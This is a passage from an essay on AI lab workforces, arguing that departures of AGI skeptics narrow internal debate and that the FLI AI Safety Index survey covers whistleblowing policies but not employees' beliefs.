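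If objectors stay away from the labs, the most lasting harm may be a narrower range of views among employees. Lab employees disagree about how dangerous AI is and how fast it should develop. They seem to disagree much less about whether to build AGI at all, and that disagreement would probably disappear first. In Marks's account, developers continue largely because they assume a less responsible company will build AGI anyway. People who doubt this assumption have the most reason to leave, and after they have gone, fewer colleagues will question it. Participants in the interview study generally said their colleagues thought much as they did.

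Some of this is normal, since a hospital also has few employees who reject medicine and would run badly if it had many. But a hospital's mistakes mainly harm people who chose to be treated there, whereas Hubinger and Marks describe a risk to everyone. People outside the labs therefore have more at stake in the quality of the labs' internal arguments than they would with an ordinary company.

Outsiders have little evidence for judging those arguments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) includes a 34-question survey of AI companies. Sixteen questions are about whistleblowing policies, and the others cover outside testing, the internal use of models, and safety practices and teams. The survey doesn't cover employees' beliefs, so it can't show whether a company with an excellent whistleblowing policy still has anyone who wants to use it.
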